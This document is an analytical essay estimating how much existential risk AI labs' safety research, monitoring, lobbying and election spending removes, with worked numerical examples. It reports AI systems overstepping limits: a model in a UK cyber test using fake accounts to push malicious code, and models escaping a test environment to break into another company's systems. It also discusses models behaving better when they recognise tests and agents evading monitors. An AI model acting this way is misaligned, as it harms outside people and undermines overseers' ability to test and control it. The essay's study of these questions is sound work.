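METR's first high-access assessment, published in November, supports this. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't assess it. Access did help METR to disagree with Anthropic on a specific point.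 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that the arrangement can work even as a check on conduct, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. These are strong reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. They matter less when evaluators test a monitoring system and find a vulnerability, since the vulnerability is real whoever finds it, but they do matter if the evaluators find nothing.

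### From failed tests to the probability of catastrophe

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a developer to accept malicious code.

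Nine out of 43 is 21%, but with a sample that small, the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model faces a similar situation in real use and how often such an action leads to catastrophe. Suppose the model faces 1,000 such situations a year and takes the harmful action in 21% of them, or 210 times. The risk is then about 0.2 microdooms a year if one in a billion of those actions leads to catastrophe, and 210 microdooms, or 2.1 bp, if one in a million does. Nobody has data on how often such actions lead to catastrophe, because none has ever done so.

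Good test results are no easier to convert into risk estimates. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, it would fail 3,000 times in a million uses. More tests would narrow the range, but only for situations like those tested.

Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. The newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains it. Suppose a model and its successor both misbehave in 20% of the situations they take to be real and never in those they take to be tests. If the first model recognises 90% of tests and its successor 99%, the measured failure rate falls from 2% to 0.2%. The safety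 team appears to have cut misbehaviour tenfold, though nothing has changed in real use.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a similar problem with published alignment benchmarks, because it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game them. Cotra, who now works at METR, adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

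The verbal probabilities in Anthropic's report are compatible with very different risk estimates. Anthropic describes severe, undetected misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in all contexts as "very unlikely", and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 0.1% and 70% gets a risk of 3 bp, while one who takes them to mean 5% and 55% gets 225 bp. Both would then have to put a number on Anthropic's separate claim that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and adjust their estimates for it.

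## What is known about a lab's safety budget

In a cost-effectiveness estimate for a grant, the cost is the amount awarded. A frontier lab has no equivalent figure for safety. Its salaries and computing bills can be added up without predicting the future, but people disagree about which of its costs count as safety spending. Labs have published a few partial figures, but these measure different things and don't add up to a budget.

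### Anthropic's 6%

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research AI now does, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing. A few days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown, which these numbers could help the public follow. In the week of 13–20 July, safety work took about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

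The 6% is a share of research computing, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research takes 55% of a lab's chips, as it does at full speed in Gan's model, 6% of research computing is 3.3% of the total, less than the 5% Gan assumed.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose to track computing partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can check chip logs more easily than how researchers spent their time. But the company also warned that the share doesn't directly measure its safety effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). For example, a researcher could spend a month working out how an AI agent might evade monitoring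 and use almost no computing.

A single week is also a small sample, in which one large safety experiment could have raised the share or one large training run could have lowered it.

EconoTimes gives the 6% without defining safety work, and such a figure can vary severalfold with the definition. Suppose a lab uses 100 units of research computing in a week. It spends 3 on studying its models' inner workings, 3 on testing safeguards, and 10 on training a new model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Safety's share is 3% if only the first counts, 6% if the first two count, and 16% if all three do.

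### From a percentage to dollars

Anthropic filed a share prospectus in October 2026, but US accounting rules don't require a company to report safety spending separately, only its total research and development expense. A company that wanted to publish a safety figure would have to devise its own method for splitting the cost of a training run between safety and other work.

The trade publication R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026. The table turns this total into a rough annual figure for safety computing:

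| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, first half of 2026 | $9.74 billion | $9.74 billion |
| Full year, if second-half spending is the same (low) or doubles (high) | $19.5 billion | $29.2 billion |
| Part that pays for computing, at 50% (low) or 90% (high) | $9.7 billion | $26.3 billion |
| Safety's 6% of that | $580 million | $1.6 billion |

The 50% and 90% are guesses, and both columns treat the July week as typical of the whole year.

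If safety staff account for 5–20% of research spending other than computing, adding their salaries brings the total to $1.1–3.8 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would spend $4–15 billion on safety in four years. Sempere put the money available to all funders of existential risk work at $3–15 billion, so a single lab may soon matter as much to the field's finances as all its donors combined.

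The same conversion can start from chips instead of accounts. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates how much computing each of five large developers uses, whether the developer owns the chips or rents them. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) combine research with serving customers, so the customers' share has to come out before the 6% applies. For every million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, the arithmetic might go like this:

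- 1 million chips × 8,760 hours × $2 an hour = $17.5 billion a year
- two thirds of that for research = $11.7 billion
- 6% of the research computing = $700 million

Rental prices of $1–3 an hour and research shares of 50–70% would give a range of $260 million to $1.1 billion per million chips. A lab with two million chips would spend twice as much. Rental prices may overstate what the lab pays if it owns its chips or has negotiated a large discount.

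### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI said that its new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, and that the company wouldn't bill customers for this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI introduced the system in response to two events. In July 2026, some of its models escaped from their test environment during tests of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In August, an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own safety framework.

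The dollar cost of monitoring depends on how much work the system covers. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on computing, monitoring a tenth of it costs $200 million and monitoring half costs $1 billion.

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research computing in one week. OpenAI's is an addition to an unstated part of its work, and it excludes the company's safety research.

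The same announcement described two measures whose costs may never appear in a safety budget. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was about to release, while staff strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards with smaller runs and evaluations. If delaying a new model costs $500 million in sales, the delay is a bigger sacrifice than $200 million of monitoring, but an accountant would record it as lower revenue rather than safety spending.

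### Counting publications

People who can't see a lab's accounts can still count its publications. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

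OpenAI's share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly. Anthropic's was clearly trending downward, which surprised Finke given the company's reputation. The 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the count is weak evidence for ranking the three labs.

A reader soon pointed out that Finke's program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place where many of its safety posts appear. Finke agreed that a second version should include them. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its frontier models, which lowers safety's share of its papers regardless of the lab's priorities.

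The same reader doubted that any public data could answer the question, because labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a lab completes 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes half of its safety work and 2% of its capability work. Safety is then 10% of its research but 74% of its publications (50 of 68). If the lab starts publishing more about its products, so that it publishes 10% of its capability work, safety's share of publications falls to 36%, even though its share of research is still 10%. Finke suggests that something similar may explain Anthropic's decline.

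### Safety work that sells

Customers pay for models that follow instructions reliably, and monitoring for misuse also catches fraud and protects the company from lawsuits. When work serves both safety and business purposes, the lab has to decide how much of the cost to assign to each.

Suppose a lab spends $100 million on making a model follow instructions, and the work removes one basis point of existential risk. If the lab had considered only its customers, it would have spent $90 million on a slightly worse version of the work, which would have removed 0.8 basis points.

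| What the lab counts | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole project | $100 million | 1 bp | $100 million |
| Only what concern for safety added | $10 million | 0.2 bp | $50 million |
| The added cost, but the whole benefit | $10 million | 1 bp | $10 million |

The last row is wrong, but it would be easy to produce by accident, because the finance department sees $10 million in the safety team's budget while the researchers who test the finished model see the full improvement in its behaviour. Either of the other rows is defensible if the reader knows which one it is. The middle row is the right one for deciding whether the extra $10 million was worth spending.

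Splitting the bill in half, as companies often do with shared costs, would charge $50 million to safety for something that added only $10 million to the company's spending.

### What the lab would have bought anyway

If another funder would have paid for a project, a grantmaker's counterfactual share of the benefit is smaller, but its cost is the same. A lab, however, may have paid for the same safety work anyway for commercial reasons. For example, if a bank would refuse to use a model without misuse monitoring, the lab would build the monitoring to serve the bank. Any estimate of what the lab's concern about extinction achieved would then exclude both the cost and the benefit of that monitoring.

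For example, a lab might spend $1 billion a year on safety and remove 10 bp of risk, at an average of $100 million per bp. Customers and regulators would have forced it to spend $700 million of that anyway, removing 8 bp. The voluntary $300 million removed only 2 bp, at $150 million each. Voluntary spending could instead be much cheaper per bp than the rest, if customers mostly care about embarrassing mistakes and the lab's own researchers choose to work on catastrophes.

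OpenAI introduced its monitoring system after its models had broken into another company's computers. Any business would have had reasons to prevent a repeat, so it would be hard to argue that all of the 20% was voluntary. The decision not to charge customers doesn't show that the spending was voluntary, because companies routinely absorb the cost of security that customers expect.

Anthropic has more legal room than most companies to spend beyond what is profitable. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes it as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of others the company affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty permits generous safety spending but doesn't set an amount. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz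 (2026) thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company might well do that to reassure investors, whatever it intended to spend, so the prospectus's tone is poor evidence about counterfactual spending.

### What the chips would otherwise do

When a grantmaker turns down a project, the money goes to another charity or stays in the bank. A lab that withholds chips from safety research will probably use them to train a stronger model or answer customers' questions. The opportunity cost of a basis point, meaning the value of whatever the funder gives up to get it, is therefore different for a lab than for a grantmaker.

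The lab may not be short of money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing. It could in principle rent more chips for safety without taking any from other teams. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025 and that the top developers together probably used less than half. However, Anthropic could also use any chip it rents for safety research on capability research, so it still gives up the capability research that chip could have done.

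A lab that uses computing for safety may give up more than the rental price. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Suppose an hour on a chip rents for $2 but is worth $6 to the capability team. Then by spending $700 million on safety computing, the company gives up capability research worth $2.1 billion.

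From the world's point of view, some of that research may be better left undone. Suppose a lab moves $100 million of computing into safety work that removes 1 bp:

| Where the computing comes from | Effect on risk of giving up the alternative | Total risk removed | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | None | 1 bp | $100 million |
| Capability research, and rivals don't catch up | Removes another 0.5 bp | 1.5 bp | $67 million |
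| Capability research, and a less careful rival takes the lead | Adds 0.7 bp | 0.3 bp | $333 million |

The safety project is identical in all three rows. The last row can't arise in Gan's single-lab model.

Funding thresholds also mean something different for a lab than for a donor. Sempere's lower threshold of about $5 million per basis point reflects what donors could get elsewhere for their money. A safety project that costs $500 million per basis point would be a terrible grant, but it could still be the best available use of a lab's spare chips if the lab would otherwise use them to build a more dangerous model sooner. A project that meets Sempere's threshold also isn't automatically the best thing the lab could do, because slowing down might remove more risk per dollar.

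### The advantage of being inside

Labs have a good argument that a dollar spent on safety achieves more with them than with anyone else. Their researchers have early access to the models and can put a new safeguard into use without asking another company's permission. OpenAI, for example, halted training for two weeks and rebuilt its defences during the pause, which no grant could have bought.

IT之家 reports that a real-time monitoring system at Anthropic checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, which works out to more than 21,000 in the month. Another system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 go to a person. An academic group could design a better monitor, but it would have no comparable stream of real behaviour to test it on. The number of blocked actions doesn't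 show how many were dangerous, and all of them could have been harmless.

The value of working inside a lab depends on how widely a result spreads. Suppose four labs each create a quarter of the risk from AI, and a $5 million project would remove 1 bp if all of them adopted its method. A team inside one lab has an 80% chance of getting that lab to use the method, while an outside team that publishes it has a 20% chance with each of the four.

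If the lab keeps its method secret, its team removes 0.2 bp in expectation (80% of a quarter) at $25 million per basis point, the same as the outside team. If the lab also publishes, and each rival has a 20% chance of adopting the method, the expected reduction rises to 0.35 bp and the cost falls to $14 million per basis point. In this example, access to the model makes the lab's spending more cost-effective than the outside team's only if the lab publishes its results.

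The lab compares more favorably with outside teams if the danger is near, because a method that takes an outside team two years to get adopted is no use against a model released next spring.

### Auditing the labels

To check a figure such as Anthropic's 6%, an outsider would need to see how the lab classifies its computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a lab log every job on its chips, including who started it and what code and data it used. The lab would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, and use AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate capability work from everything else. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify.

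Their proposal gives the example of an invented lab that uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for other research, and 4% for classifiers that check for misuse. If all of the other research is about safety, the lab could truthfully say that safety gets 4% of its computing, 6% of its research computing, or 8% of its computing with the classifiers included. A regular disclosure with fixed categories would at least stop a lab from picking the most flattering figure.

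The audit is meant to make a slowdown enforceable. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs something like it, because a lab could otherwise break the rules on unmonitored chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year, though they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the plan.

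This purpose affects how the audit treats work that serves both safety and capabilities. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, such work counts as capability research if it improves capabilities at all. Westover and Sheffield (2026) defend this kind of caution in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else, since labs under a cap would have a strong incentive to relabel it. They also treat activities that use little computing as negligible.

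Both choices make sense for a speed limit, but they would make the safety budget look too small in a cost-effectiveness estimate. All $100 million of the earlier instruction-following project would count as capabilities spending, including the $10 million the lab added for safety, and a team of fifty people who mostly read and write would add almost nothing to the safety total. An evaluator could still use the audited figure as a minimum and add salaries from the payroll.

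Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could limit the audit's error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to evade it. This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6%. If the error is 6% of all the lab's computing, an auditor could easily confirm the fall in capability research from 64% to 19% in the proposal's slowdown example. But safety research is only 4% of the total in the original example, so the same audit couldn't reliably distinguish it from zero or from 10%. If instead the error is 6% of each category's own size, the 4% would be accurate to about a quarter of a percentage point, which is far more precise than necessary when the risk reduction is uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

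Penalties might do as much as the checks to make labs label their spending honestly. Dean and Larsen want labs to put the disclosures first in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial reports or another channel where a false statement has serious consequences. Executives who could face legal liability for the figure would probably check it more carefully.

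The most useful part of the disclosure for a cost-effectiveness model may be a minor item, the descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capability research. The lab would pick these projects at random, in proportion to the computing they used. An evaluator could then judge whether a product team would have paid for each one anyway. If the answer was yes for 12 of the 30, about 40% of the computing outside capability research would have happened regardless, though with so few projects the true share could be anywhere from 23% to 59%.

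## From a policy office's budget to risk reduction

A lab's policy office spends its money on salaries, lobbyists and political donations, so an audit of the lab's chips would reveal almost nothing about that spending. US law requires companies to publicly disclose some of it. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell what the money achieved, because that depends on what politicians would have done without it.

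A grantmaker would estimate the effect of policy work in steps:

**basis points per dollar = a × m × k ÷ C**

Here *a* is the increase in the chance that a measure becomes law, and *m* is the number of basis points of risk the measure removes if it passes and regulators enforce it. *k* is the share of that reduction that lasts, and *C* is the cost.

Suppose a lab spends $20 million campaigning for a law that would let government inspectors test powerful models before release. The campaign raises the law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points, from 30% to 32%. The law would remove 50 bp of existential risk, but only half of that would last, because a later government might repeal it. The campaign therefore removes 0.02 × 50 × 0.5 = 0.5 bp, at $40 million per basis point. All of these inputs are invented. Halving or doubling them one at a time changes the cost per basis point as follows:

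| Input | Starting value | Cost per bp if halved | Cost per bp if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the chance of passing | 2 points | $80 million | $20 million |
| Risk removed if enforced | 50 bp | $80 million | $20 million |
| Share that lasts | 50% | $80 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the campaign | $20 million | $20 million | $80 million |

If all four inputs move in the favourable direction, the cost falls to $2.5 million per basis point, which would meet even Sempere's lower threshold, but if they all move the other way, it rises to $640 million.

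The lab knows what it spent, but nobody can observe a two-point rise in a law's chance of passing, because the law either passes or fails. To reliably detect a rise from 30% to 32%, a researcher would need about 8,400 similar bills with a campaign behind them and another 8,400 without one. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, and those bills are not very similar to one another.

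The law might also raise risk, for instance by slowing careful companies while others carry on. If it has a 75% chance of removing 50 bp and a 25% chance of adding 50 bp, its expected effect is a reduction of 25 bp, and the campaign's cost doubles to $80 million per basis point. If the law would have passed three years later anyway, the campaign gets credit only for the law's effect during those three years.

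### A hundredfold misunderstanding

Grantmakers have tried this kind of estimate before. A landscape analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum modelled what a funder could achieve by improving powerful institutions, such as the Executive Office of the US President. A commenter who tried to work out its cost-effectiveness found three possible answers, depending on how long the spending lasted and how many institutions it covered:

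| Reading | Total spending | Risk removed | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million a year for 10 years | $1 billion | 100 bp | 100 |
| $100 million a year for a century | $10 billion | 100 bp | 10 |
| $100 million a year for a century on each of 10 institutions | $100 billion | 100 bp | 1 |

Spending for a hundred years instead of ten multiplies the cost by ten, and paying separately for each of ten institutions multiplies it by ten again. The risk reduction stays the same, so the cost per basis point rises from $10 million to $1 billion. On Linch's scale, a funder should happily pay $10 million per basis point but probably not $1 billion.

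One of the analysts replied that the first answer was correct. In the model, the funder would make a single payment of $100 million per institution, perhaps spread over several years, and the benefits would arrive over the century. The "$100 million a year" in the summary was based on the funder working on several institutions.

As the commenter understood the model, for example, spending on the presidency would halve the existential risk that comes from the president's office, but 40% of that improvement would have happened anyway, which left a reduction of 13.5 bp. (These figures imply that the office accounts for 45 bp of risk.) A basis point then costs $740 million if the spending is $10 billion, or $7.4 million if it is $100 million.

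The commenter still thought the estimate was quite optimistic after this explanation. The analyst warned against trusting the absolute numbers, because the model's main purpose was to compare institutions. If every estimate were ten times too high, the ranking would stay the same. But a lab that wants to compare lobbying with safety research needs accurate absolute numbers.

### What the lobbying reports show

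Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million for the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) noted that both were company records. In the second quarter, Anthropic's spending rose to $1.97 million and OpenAI's to $1.2 million. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million and Alphabet $5.3 million that quarter.

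By POGO's count, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. This figure isn't comparable with the others, because it implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the three companies' totals in Issue One's analysis add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic's federal lobbying costs about $8 million a year, less than 1% of the rough estimate of $1.1–3.8 billion for its safety spending. If all of that lobbying money went toward the hypothetical testing law, it would have to raise the law's chance of passing by about a third of a percentage point to reduce risk at $100 million per basis point. Lobbying looks cost-effective in this kind of model because the budgets are small and a law can affect every lab at once. But the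 records would look the same whether the lobbyists had raised the chance by that much, lowered it by that much or made no difference.

The reports also don't show how much of the money went to safety. In its second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026), Anthropic listed AI oversight, regulations and standards, but also energy infrastructure, health care, children's online safety and military procurement. Filers give one total for all issues combined. If a quarter of the $1.97 million went to safety, the relevant cost is about $490,000, and if three quarters did, it is about $1.5 million. The federal total also leaves out lobbying in state capitals and the salaries of policy staff whose work doesn't legally count as lobbying.

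### Election money on both sides

AI companies and their executives have spent far more on political activity that these reports don't cover. Much of the money has gone through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the investor Ron Conway, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Its backers want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026.

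A rival network, Public First, started a few months later to counter it and supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave $1 million. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, New York Post, 2026) reports that the company has given $40 million in two donations to an affiliated group, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, The Intercept, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its donations from being used on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because the group can pay for policy advocacy with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

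Anyone adding up a lab's policy budget has to decide whether to include its executives' donations. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but an OpenAI executive, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future. Anthropic also has a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, which gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily and can each legally give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

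According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill, was running for Congress. Leading the Future attacked him, groups close to Anthropic supported him, and in June he lost to Micah Lasher.

It isn't clear whether the race made regulation more or less likely. The result looks like a win for the opponents of regulation, but Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, as Hashim and Irwin point out. Bores thinks the spending drew attention to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of The Intercept's analysis.

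An election adds another step to the chain. Suppose $10 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by 5 points, and having that candidate in Congress raises the testing law's chance of passing by 1 point. The money then raises the law's chance by 0.05 points and removes 0.0125 bp of risk, at $800 million per basis point. The donors may care more about how the race affects other legislators. If it makes them more willing to support the law, and this raises the law's chance by half a point, the indirect effect is ten times as large as the direct one. If it makes them less willing and lowers the law's chance by half a point, the indirect effect is equally large but increases risk.

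Sorting the money by donor can also mislead. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, and that spending is hard to count as money against regulation.

By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the PACs backed lost in November. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it has an interest in that interpretation, and candidates lose for many reasons unrelated to AI.

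### Lobbying for the company's own interests

A charity that campaigns for a testing law usually wants little else from the government. A lab also wants contracts, electricity and favourable rules for its products, and getting some of these may increase risk.

Suppose a lab's policy office costs $20 million a year. It spends $8 million campaigning for the testing law, which removes 0.5 bp of risk, and $12 million on getting faster permits for data centres, which adds 0.2 bp by speeding up AI development. The safety campaign alone costs $16 million per basis point removed. The whole office removes 0.3 bp, at about $67 million per basis point. The lab might reasonably report the first figure when deciding whether to expand the campaign, but it shouldn't use it to describe the office.

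One proposal often serves both purposes. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that the labs have been lobbying on antitrust. Permission to cooperate could help them agree to slow down, or help them avoid competing. Critics see a similar commercial benefit in Anthropic's support for regulation. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told the Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

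A lab's motives for supporting a law don't change how much safer that law makes AI, but they do affect two of the inputs. A company that would profit from the law might have lobbied for it anyway, which lowers the counterfactual share. The company also has a reason to prefer the version of a bill that hurts its rivals most, which may not be the version that removes the most risk.

### When opponents spend too

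The worked case assumes that nobody reacts to the lab's $20 million. Suppose opponents respond with new money of their own, and each of their dollars lowers the law's chance by as much as one of the lab's dollars raises it:

| Opponents' extra spending | Net change in the law's chance | Risk removed | Cost to the lab per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 points | 0.5 bp | $40 million |
| $10 million | +1 point | 0.25 bp | $80 million |
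| $15 million | +0.5 points | 0.125 bp | $160 million |
| $25 million | −0.5 points | −0.125 bp | None: risk rises |

This table should include only the opposing spending that the lab provokes. If opponents would have spent $20 million anyway, a lab that matches their spending has gained 2 points even if the law's chance stays the same, because that chance would otherwise have fallen. Public First's supporters can make this argument because Leading the Future came first.

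Leading the Future provoked a reaction too. Hashim and Irwin think its founders underestimated how much money would be raised against it by people worried about AI safety, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's staff also created a backlash, without using a super PAC, that led Brockman to withdraw a $25 million donation, nearly as much as the network had spent by then.

Hashim and Irwin also argue that voters want AI regulation so strongly that "no amount of PAC money can overcome that". If they are right, both Leading the Future and its opponents wasted much of their money, because regulation was coming anyway. A safety campaign achieves the most when public opinion is almost evenly divided, or when voters agree on regulation in general but legislators haven't settled the details.

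### Political backlash

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its stance on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). The company thought that government hostility could cost it revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Axios took the warning to be about the Trump administration, which Anthropic didn't name, and reported that the company had no plans to change its behaviour (cited in Political Wire, *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*, 2026).

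Unlike an AI lab, an advocacy charity that annoys the government has no models for officials to restrict. In 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The controls may therefore have reflected a real concern about the models rather than a political grudge. Outsiders can't easily tell which, so the chance of retaliation is hard to estimate even after the fact.

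Suppose the $20 million campaign has a 5% chance of provoking government retaliation that costs the lab $1 billion. The expected loss is $50 million, which raises the total cost to $70 million, or $140 million per basis point. The lab's shareholders should use that figure. For everyone else, the loss matters less if another company takes over the lost sales, but more if that company is less careful. Retaliation could also harm the law if officials come to see the law as the project of a company they dislike.

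Some of a lab's lobbying may only repair this kind of damage. Anthropic's lobbying spending grew rapidly as it clashed with the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. If a lab spends $5 million to undo a restriction that its campaign provoked, that money is part of the campaign's cost, although it can't be identified from the lobbying reports.

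### What a lab knows that outsiders don't

But a lab has technical knowledge that outside advocates lack. Its engineers know what an unreleased model can do, how long a safety test takes, and which requirements a company could meet without making anything safer. The lab may also be more believable than a charity when it says its own technology is dangerous, particularly if it asks for rules that would cost it money.

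Officials listen to labs, and few charities have the same kind of access. OpenAI worked with the White House on an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. The order set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government up to 30 days to check a model for cybersecurity risks before release.

The value of a voluntary scheme depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose the scheme removes 5 bp of risk, but legislators then think the problem is under control, and the chance of a binding law that would remove 50 bp falls by 15 percentage points. The lower chance of a law adds 7.5 bp of expected risk, so the scheme raises risk by 2.5 bp overall. If the scheme instead makes the law more likely by showing legislators that testing is practical, it removes more than 5 bp.

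Labs have also supplied much of the evidence that AI is dangerous. Hashim and Irwin blame Leading the Future's troubles partly on public reaction to the year's incidents of AI systems going rogue. Labs investigated several of these incidents themselves and published their findings. Those reports may have done more for regulation than the $40 million in donations, but it would be strange to credit a policy office with the political effects of its own company's accidents.

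Technical knowledge probably matters most when a law is being drafted. Suppose the lab's engineers spend $2 million helping legislators improve the testing law, which has a 30% chance of passing, so that it would remove 60 bp instead of 50. If half of the reduction lasts, their work removes 0.3 × 10 × 0.5 = 1.5 bp, three times as much as the $20 million campaign, at $1.3 million per basis point.

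The same engineers could instead add an exemption that suits their employer and cuts the law's effect to 40 bp, which would add 1.5 bp of risk. Legislators would need independent experts to tell the two edits apart.

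## One lab budget run through the models

This section estimates how many basis points (bp) of existential risk a hypothetical lab removes by spending $1 billion a year on safety research. That is slightly below the rough range of $1.1–3.8 billion for Anthropic. The money pays for salaries and computing, and the policy office has a separate budget. The inputs below are unmeasured assumptions that an informed person could hold.

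### Three ready-made prices

The quickest answer comes from dividing $1 billion by one of Sempere's figures for a basis point:

| Price per basis point | What the price represents | Basis points for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | What funders with scarce money should gladly pay | 185 |
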